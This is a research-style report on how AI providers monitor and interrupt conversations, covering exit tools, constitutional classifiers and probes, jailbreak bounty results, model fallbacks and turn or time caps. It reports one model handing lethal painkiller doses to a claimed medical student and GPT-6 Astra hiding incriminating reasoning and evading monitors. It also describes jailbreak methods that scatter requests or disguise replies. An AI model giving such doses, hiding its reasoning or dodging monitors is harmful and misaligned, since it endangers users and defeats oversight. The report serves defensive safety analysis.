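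| Persistent harmful requests | 16 | 8 |
| Unproductive repetition | 8 | 2 |
| Ordinary frustration | 12 | 2 |
| Verbal abuse | 16 | 0 |
| Pressure to obey | 12 | 0 |
| Emotional dependency | 12 | 0 |
| User in crisis | 8 | 0 |

The model followed the crisis rule every time, though eight conversations are too few to show that it always would. It never ended a conversation because of verbal abuse, although that was one of the reasons it had been given for doing so. In one conversation it kept answering insults with haiku.

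In two of the conversations with persistent harmful requests, the model supplied the forbidden information and never used the tool. One user, claiming to be a medical student, asked for the lethal doses of five common painkillers, and the model immediately provided a table. When the user followed the script and complained of being blocked, the model replied that it had already given the full answer, and it later repeated the table. Mehta argues that an exit tool only enforces a judgement the model has already made. Here the model had judged the request acceptable, so it had no reason to end the chat.

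Mehta also found that when the model had the tool, it was slightly more conciliatory towards abusive users and those making harmful requests, by 0.47 and 0.44 points on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence, since the samples were small and another copy of Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring, but it doesn't support the idea that being able to end a chat makes a model firmer.

An independent safeguard has to work when the model's judgement fails. The model's option to end the chat cannot be relied on for this, because the same model makes the decision after reading the same conversation. The best evidence that it might still work comes from jailbreak tests by Ensign and colleagues, in which some models chose to leave even when they no longer refused. But a jailbreak at the start of a chat is different from dozens of turns of gradual concessions. Apart from the real conversations, their tests had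 at most three user messages, and they list users who become more hostile over time as a case that still needs study.

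## How monitors outside the model detect harm

A monitor scores text or the model's internal activations for harm. Because it doesn't take part in the conversation, it has no earlier concessions to stay consistent with. What it can detect depends first on how much of the conversation it receives.

### What each view misses

Suppose the man from the invented chat starts a new chat and asks four questions in separate messages. He asks when the late shift usually ends at a large warehouse, whether managers tend to leave before or after their staff, whether industrial estates keep their street lights on all night, and how long the police take to reach such places after midnight. The model answers each question in a sentence or two.

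Anyone thinking about a night job could have sent any of these messages, and none of the replies contains anything dangerous. A monitor that scores each message alone, or each question with its answer, would pass all four. But read in order, the questions look like preparation for waiting for someone in the dark. A monitor that reads the whole conversation might detect this, but not with certainty, because a night worker who is afraid of the walk to her car could ask the same things. If the man spread his questions over four chats, that monitor would also receive them one at a time.

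| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | An openly harmful request, before the model replies | A request split into harmless-looking parts, and anything the model adds unasked |
| The reply as the model writes it | Harmful text, however innocent the request looked | A disguised reply that makes sense only alongside the request |
| The exchange (a message and its reply) | A harmless-looking reply that the request makes harmful | Harm that builds up over many exchanges |
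| The whole conversation | Escalation, and aims that only several messages together reveal | Anything in the user's other chats |
| Several conversations on one account | Patterns over days or weeks | Other accounts, and history the provider doesn't keep |

A monitor that reads more context costs more to run, because it processes more text, and it requires the provider to keep more of what people write. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has expanded the context that its monitors read for users it rates as high risk, to catch cyber misuse. The monitors presumably read less context for other users.

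OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. The reasoning can reveal what the model intends before it acts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Monitors that depend on written reasoning may become less useful as models change.

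### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of how it builds its monitors for weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes building a classifier from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while blocked content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

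Sharma and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples, which protected better and cost less than having a language model judge each message from written instructions. They generated most of the examples by machine. A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests for every category on the list, then wrote both harmful and harmless replies. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. They also had a model invent more attacks, some spread over several turns. They added harmless text from contractors so that the classifier would learn what ordinary use looks like. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and repeat the process.

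### Scoring an unfinished reply

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier has to work on unfinished text, because chat apps display a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete reply will be harmful (y = 1), given its first k tokens. If the estimate crosses a set threshold, the system halts the reply.

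The researchers labeled every opening portion of a harmful reply as harmful, so the classifier learned to predict harm before it appeared. As training continued, they gradually replaced the classifier's current estimate with its highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches live use, where one high score is enough to end the reply.

Even when a classifier scores a conversation correctly, the system may fail to stop it. In Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifier because an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

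For those tests, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

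But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for ordinary use. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 sampled conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The bounty hunters had not attacked this version, so the strongest evidence of protection comes from the earlier version, not the one with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty for the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round than the one Sharma and colleagues describe.

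### Judging the exchange in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past monitors that checked input and output separately. In one, the user scatters a request through harmless material and has the model put it together. In the other, the model disguises its reply so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. These attacks also make the model worse at the task. When researchers tested two attacks that combined both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The difference between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

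The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then scores each new part of the reply together with what came before. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now checked the output.

They recovered the cost by checking in two stages. The first uses a probe, a simple formula that reuses the activations the model has already computed:

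p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the set of activations, w is a set of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A single odd word can produce a high score, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues also trained it differently from the 2025 output classifier, giving the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Two replies may share a harmless opening before one of them turns to dangerous detail. If the probe had to predict the outcome from the opening alone, its best estimate of the chance of harm would be 50%. The weighting lets it score the opening as harmless and raise the score when the dangerous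 detail appears.

The probe screens every exchange. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users. The final score combines the two, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This improves accuracy because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are.

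People again tried to break each version, this time to get answers to eight weapons questions. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows computation relative to the old pair of classifiers, which is set at 100.

| System | High-risk discoveries | Attempts | Discoveries per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real queries refused |
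|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The protection figures also suggest an improvement, but they rest on so few discoveries that one or two more would change the later rates considerably, and the systems guarded different models. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier and a larger one. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,736 hours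 of attempts.

Anthropic says refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the old design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused, which could include some harmful ones.

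All these tests concern weapons, and the researchers don't break down the results by conversation length. The exchange classifier reads each reply in its full conversational context, and some participants in the 2025 programme tried escalating gradually. This gives some reason to expect the classifier to detect slow escalation, but nobody has measured how it performs across 60 turns.

Other monitors use similar designs. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, also screen activations first and then use a classifier to decide. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, cites several studies that used probes as a low-compute first line of defence against misuse, and one in which probes detected attacks written in cipher better than language models did. OpenAI's first tier only identifies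 the topic.

### Choosing the threshold

To use a monitor's scores, the provider has to choose a threshold above which it will act. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.9, the monitor flags 60 of the harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones. At 0.5, it flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. The lower threshold reduces the misses from 40 to 10, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Because harmful conversations are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce more false flags than correct ones.

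Sharma and colleagues capped false alarms and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that cap. The classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The cap was 5% for single-turn queries. False alarms also depend on how much the constitution, or set of rules, covers. With the same method, a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon gave a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, compared with an increase of 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone.

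When a miss could be catastrophic, a provider may accept many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon researchers still found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

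Some false alarms occur because harmless content looks harmful. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that the filters may react to encoded strings, including identifiers from version-control software, because they look like attempts to hide a message. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Other errors occur because the text doesn't show whether the user has a legitimate purpose. A security tester with permission to break into a company's network and a criminal without it might send the same request. Anthropic expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It now offers verified security professionals three tiers of access for some of its other models.

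A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful content. OpenAI announced one in November 2026 for images of child sexual abuse. In the company's early tests, it cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

Anthropic attempted a similar improvement to Fable 5's biology monitor. At launch, the monitor blocked almost all biology questions, which then went to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks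 by about 85%. Fable 5 should now usually answer questions about a lab result. Questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the other model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and doesn't show how common fallbacks were before the change. SecurityWeek reported at launch that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a fallback, so the change affects a small share of all sessions, though probably a large share of those about biology. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses them. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

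### Which harms providers monitor

The most detailed public evidence concerns weapons and cyber misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe live monitoring for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and Anthropic's weapons filters also cover radiological and nuclear material. These filters are deliberately narrow. Sonnet 4.5's filters are meant to stop long, end-to-end weapons projects. Fable 5's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams that involve no hacking, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects.

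For self-harm and violence, OpenAI describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations. The company tests it on difficult cases where usually no single message reveals the user's intent, much like the four questions about the warehouse. It reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on these tests. The safeguard appears to inform the model's reply rather than stop it, so the outcome still depends on the model.

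There is less evidence about monitoring for delusion and emotional dependence. OpenAI trains its models not to encourage relationships that are exclusive or foster dependence. It reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Those tests score the model's replies, so they can't show whether a monitor would detect the problem if the model failed.

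Harms that build up over many conversations are hard to define in a constitution. Instructions for purifying a restricted chemical are dangerous in any chat, but a message telling a lonely user that the chatbot is glad to hear from him may be harmless the first time and part of a problem after three months of nightly conversations. Training a classifier also requires people to agree on what counts as harmful, and the clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study could not reliably agree about individual turns.

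Outside testing raises doubts about how well monitoring works in practice, even for self-harm. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, alerts came only for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. That would fit a monitor that flags an account only after warning signs accumulate, which would be poor at detecting a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

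OpenAI disputes the findings. The company suggests that the testing may have taken place before all the parental controls were active, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. The missing alerts also don't show which step failed, since a monitor could have flagged the conversations without OpenAI notifying the parents.

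## What happens when a monitor fires

After a monitor flags a message, the provider can show a warning, halt the reply, pause the chat or pass the request to another model. Whether the conversation can continue depends largely on what stays in the context, because the model and the monitor both process that context again at the next turn.

### Warnings and halted replies

A warning changes the conversation least. For some years ChatGPT put an orange notice on certain messages to tell users that they might have broken OpenAI's rules, but the conversation could continue. OpenAI removed many of these notices in February 2025. The app usually shows such a notice only to the user, so the model never reads it. If the man in the invented chat had seen one at turn 27, the reply at turn 28 would have been the same. To change the reply, a provider has to add something to the model's context, such as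 the extra instructions Anthropic sometimes adds for Claude.

When a monitor halts a reply, the user may see part of the answer or none of it. People who write fiction in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, describe both in the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* The first poster says that for more than a year, the filter stopped the text at the point of the violation and left the earlier text on the screen, so writers could reword the scene or continue from there. Then, while the poster was using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the filter began replacing the whole reply with "Content blocked".

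Erasing a reply gives little protection if the user has already read it. One person in the thread recorded the screen and could quote the text that appeared before the reply vanished. Erasure also leaves honest users guessing which sentence caused the block. Another person wrote a missing reply by hand to continue the story, and the filter blocked the next one too. A respondent who seems to work for Google had not seen the change and asked for a recording, so the thread doesn't show that the company changed anything on purpose.

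Google lets users of AI Studio adjust its filters for harassment, hate, sexual content and dangerous content, although people in the thread complained that the settings made little difference. Microsoft supplies similar filters with the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. These filters return an error when they block a user's message and label a reply "content_filter" when they cut it short. By default, Microsoft checks each piece of text before showing it. Customers can instead show text immediately and check it afterwards, which makes the app faster but can let some harmful text through before the filter reacts.

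### Why one blocked message can block the next

When a monitor halts a reply on Anthropic's API, the developer receives a "refusal" that usually names a category, such as cyber, biology or "general harms", and includes a short explanation to show to the user. Anthropic requires the developer to edit or clear the conversation history before the same model can continue. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), retrying without this change fails because the refused content is still in the history and triggers the same block.

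Suppose the monitor blocks the man's request for details about the car at turn 59, so he asks for help with his letter of complaint instead. If the job-advice company's software adds this message to the history, the provider receives it together with turn 59, and the monitor is likely to block it too. The man would then see a refusal to help with a letter. Sending further harmless messages wouldn't solve the problem, because the software would send turn 59 with each of them.

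The company could delete turn 59 and continue from turn 58. That would keep the work on the letter, but also the scene from turn 42, which had made the later request easier for the model to accept. Clearing the whole history would remove the scene, but also the refusal at turn 28 and the remark about four days without sleep, which a monitor or a careful model could have used as warning signs. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history whenever it receives a refusal. This is easy to program, but it may be a poor choice for a service whose users have long conversations.

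A user whose conversation is blocked may not know what to remove. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the monitors also check the app's memory, uploaded files, web search results and material from connected services. Any of these can cause a block even if the user typed nothing risky.

Developers can miss blocks too. Anthropic warns that software that checks only for errors will never record a refusal, because the API returns it as a successful response. If the monitor fires before the model has written anything, that response contains no text, and a badly built service might show the man an empty message.

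### Pausing the chat or switching models

In Anthropic's own apps, when a request to one of its newer models is blocked, the app either pauses the chat or sends the request to another model, depending on the user's settings and the subject. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a request that would otherwise go to another model pauses the chat, with its history intact. The user can then edit the message and try again, or send it unchanged to a less capable model, without needing approval from anyone at Anthropic.

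Automatic switching is on by default. The app sends the blocked request to a less capable model in the same chat, shows a notice, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The chat then stays with that model. Users can switch back at any time, but the old request is still in the context and may cause another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

Which model takes over depends on the subject and the original model. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of generally available models, with Opus below it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the switches for the newer Opus models, and the table lists them alongside those for Fable.

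| Subject of the blocked request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmless and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Developing frontier AI models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended fallback on the API | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

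Sending a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the strongest models have. It also lets a provider release a model with very broad monitors, since people who trigger them by mistake still get an answer. Anthropic says the alternative to starting with a broad biology classifier was delaying Fable 5. But switching to a weaker model would do little about the man's request, because an older model could probably explain how to tamper with a car just as well. The provider would need to withhold the answer or send the request to a more cautious model.

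On the API, fallback happens only if the developer asks for it. After one fallback, Anthropic normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for the first model at every turn when the monitor would probably block it again. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a code computed from the text) instead of the messages.

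The monitor may also fire partway through a reply. If the text is already appearing on the screen, the second model continues from the unfinished reply. If the developer asked to receive the reply all at once, Anthropic drops the unfinished part and the second model starts over. Continuing the reply avoids a visible gap, but the second model then has to continue text that triggered a monitor. The second model has its own safety systems, which may block the continuation.

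Outside tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 give some idea of how these switches affect ordinary users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's monitors had blocked, and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. On these questions, switching to Opus 4.8 prevented most of the drop in score that the blocks would have caused.

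Switching to Opus 4.8 seems to have helped less with Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology monitor, so fewer science questions should now trigger it.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

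Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A fourth safeguard, for requests for help developing frontier AI models, gave users no notice. The company disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original description of the safeguard, which the company has since rewritten. When the safeguard detected a request it was designed to catch, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. The company said it could do this by altering the prompt, by using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or by making small adjustments to the model through extra training. The user would not see a warning or a change of model.

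Press accounts differed on what the safeguard targeted. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described limits on using the model for AI research, while Gizmodo described a guardrail against training other AI models. Anthropic described the target more narrowly, giving as examples building the systems for a model's first stage of training, building the infrastructure to train across many machines, and designing specialised chips. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders could hardly check this estimate, since the people affected had no way of knowing that they were.

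According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restricted these requests because it was concerned that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The safeguard was meant to avoid helping the people most willing to ignore those terms.

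People complained within hours, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening the same model for everyone else. According to Fortune (2026), Howard proposed that the leading company should instead stop using its top model for such work, while others keep their access.

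Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice in the apps, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. This addressed the secrecy but not Howard's other objection. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic has kept it for Fable 5.1 and added a similar one to Opus 5.5.

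The hidden method also raised a question about model welfare, because early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and Anthropic observed what it called apparent distress. The company found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched. It reports that the model preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns.

### Telling users without helping attackers

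*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports how Anthropic explained its original choice to hide the safeguards. Through ClaudeDevs, its account for developers, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false alarms.

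An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt failed, and can change a few words and keep trying until no notice appears. To withstand this, the monitor also has to catch requests that merely resemble forbidden ones, including some innocent requests. A narrower monitor may be enough if the attacker cannot easily tell which attempts worked. Anthropic therefore warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms while the company improved the classifiers. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version and may be too low for the visible one.

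This is a real advantage of secrecy, but people whom a safeguard affects by mistake are much worse off when it is hidden. They get a worse answer, may rely on it, and don't know there is an error to report. The answer also stays in the context, so the model may build on it in later turns. Even users who were never affected have reason to wonder whether a weak answer was deliberate. One developer who replied to the announcement said that, while the safeguard was silent, nobody could tell whether test results were comparable.

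Secrecy also protects less well against an expert, such as a skilled competitor, who could run the code the model supplied or ask another model the same question and notice that something was wrong. Anthropic's critics had a good case, because the hidden safeguard was most likely to mislead people who trusted the answer.

A switch between models can also be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded Fable 5's fallbacks in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. At launch, the API sent no special signal in streamed replies if the switch came before the first word, although the usage record listed both models. The API now marks such a switch at the start of the reply. Later turns that go straight to the second model have no marker, so developers have to check which model answered.

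Anthropic has since begun to charge for some blocked requests, which discourages probing without hiding anything. When Fable 5 launched, a request cost nothing if the monitor blocked it before the model wrote any text. By September 2026, the company was charging for such blocks when they concerned biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of private reasoning. It says these categories have the lowest false-alarm rates. One blocked request costs little, but the charges add up for someone who sends thousands of variants. However, users also pay when the monitor blocks a harmless request in these categories by mistake.

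### OpenAI's routing of sensitive messages

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute nine months earlier, over conversations about users' feelings. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

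Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system, then in testing, chose a model separately for each message, so a switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The man's remark at turn 51 about not having slept might have brought in the second model for turn 52, and the original model could have been back by turn 54. In Anthropic's apps, by contrast, the second model stays until the user changes it.

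Many of the people who objected were paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o and liked its manner. They complained that the tone changed mid-conversation without notice, that ordinary emotional remarks could trigger a switch to another model, and that they couldn't turn the switching off. Some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Being able to ask which model was responding didn't satisfy them, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking.

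The purpose of OpenAI's switch nevertheless suited this kind of harm better than a fallback to a weaker model would. GPT-4o did much worse than the newer GPT-5.2 in the delusion tests by Nicholls and colleagues, so the choice of model can matter a lot. But the second model still has to continue from the first one's replies, and it has little chance to change the course of a conversation if it takes over for only one message at a time.

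OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the switch that had angered many of its users. The safety summaries it introduced later that year could reduce the need to change models, but it is unclear how often ChatGPT still switches models when a conversation becomes sensitive.

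## Limits by turn count and by time

A provider can also interrupt a conversation without judging its content, by capping the number of messages in a chat, limiting use per day, or reminding people to take a break after a long session. These rules cost almost nothing to run, and disguising a request does not get around them, because they depend only on the amount of use.

These limits also apply to every user alike. If one long chat in 1,000 is harmful, a cap on length stops 999 harmless chats for each harmful one. The harmless chats might be with people revising for an exam, fixing a program or writing a novel.

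A cap on turns limits how much earlier conversation can influence the next reply, while a daily limit reduces the total time someone spends with the chatbot. A maximum chat length usually exists because a model can process only a certain amount of text at once. When a chat outgrows that amount, the app has to close it, or drop or summarise the oldest messages. Dropping them can weaken safety. In the invented chat, the refusal at turn 28 would disappear before the car scene at turn 42. A break reminder gives an absorbed user a moment to decide whether to go on, but doesn't enforce a limit.

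### Bing Chat's cap in 2023

Microsoft launched the preview of Bing Chat in February 2023 with no limit on conversation length. Bing gave strange or rude replies in some long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post announcing the change, defines a turn as a user's question together with Bing's reply, so 5 of its turns are 10 as other sections of this report count them.

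After the fifth exchange, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic by clicking a broom icon, which cleared the context. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". This is plausible, because Bing's odd replies stayed in the context and could lead to more. Clearing the context removed them all, so Microsoft didn't need to work out which reply had caused the others.

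Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is little help in estimating how many people the cap inconvenienced, because the cap ended chats at 10 messages and Microsoft didn't give the share of chats that ran longer than that.

Users complained on social media, and Microsoft soon began to relax the limits. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the company said it intended to bring back longer chats and was looking for a responsible way to do so. It also promised to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily chat total. According to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, it did so when it raised the limit to 100 exchanges a day.

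| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Messages per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, first cap | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 12 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Next increase | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| Following increase | 20 | 40 | 200 |

Microsoft did not publicise every change to the limit, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* relied on online reports for the rise to eight. The limit then briefly fell back to six because of what a Microsoft executive called a "regression", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. Windows Central joked in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* that the increases could become a weekly story, and its *Microsoft just fixed local searches in Bing Chat* mentions the rise to 20 among several other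 changes.

When the limit reached ten exchanges, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that engineers' "steady progress" on quality gave the company confidence to expand testing. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reproduces his message, which includes no measurements. Microsoft seems to have used the cap as a stopgap while it improved the model, but outsiders could not check whether ten exchanges were now as safe as five had been.

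Later research suggests that a good cap is hard to choose. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, most of the decline in safe replies had happened by the model's sixth reply. Bing's first cap would have ended those conversations after the fifth reply, too late to prevent much of that decline. A cap of 20 exchanges would have prevented only some of the slower decline that followed. The exact numbers may not apply to Bing, which used a different model.

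A cap on conversation length may also fail to restrict people who return often. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the logs of 19 users, whose median conversation had 14 messages. Bing's limit of eight exchanges would have allowed a conversation of that length.

### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often in role-play that continues over many sessions. In December 2024 the company announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the service. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduce that limit.

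The company kept other features for teenagers, and in November 2025 it introduced Stories, a more guided form of interactive fiction. Teenagers could still use characters in Stories, but the format left less room for a private, open-ended relationship with a chatbot.

A limit of two hours a day is weak protection against attachment. A teenager who used the full two hours every day would still spend 14 hours a week with the same character. Closing open-ended chat to minors addresses attachment more directly, but it also ends their harmless role-play.

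Both rules require the provider to know which users are minors. Character.AI said it would introduce new age checks along with the ban. Such checks can fail. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports that, in tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even after the user claimed to be 13.

### OpenAI's break reminders

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* (Shibu, 2025) describes a sample pop-up from the company, headed "Just checking in", that asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user has to select "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI didn't announce how often the pop-ups would appear, but said it would keep adjusting them to feel natural.

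OpenAI also said it judged success by whether people came back, not by how long they stayed, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). By that measure, a user who takes a break and returns the next day still counts as a success. But so does a lonely person who returns every night, which means the measure would not reveal growing dependence.

Teenagers have since received more of these controls. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published in July, described more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. In August the company launched a separate teen version, which it applies automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that the user is under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists break reminders among the features, along with Quiet Hours, which parents can set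 if they have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI had earlier described these as blackout hours, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Some laws now require reminders too.

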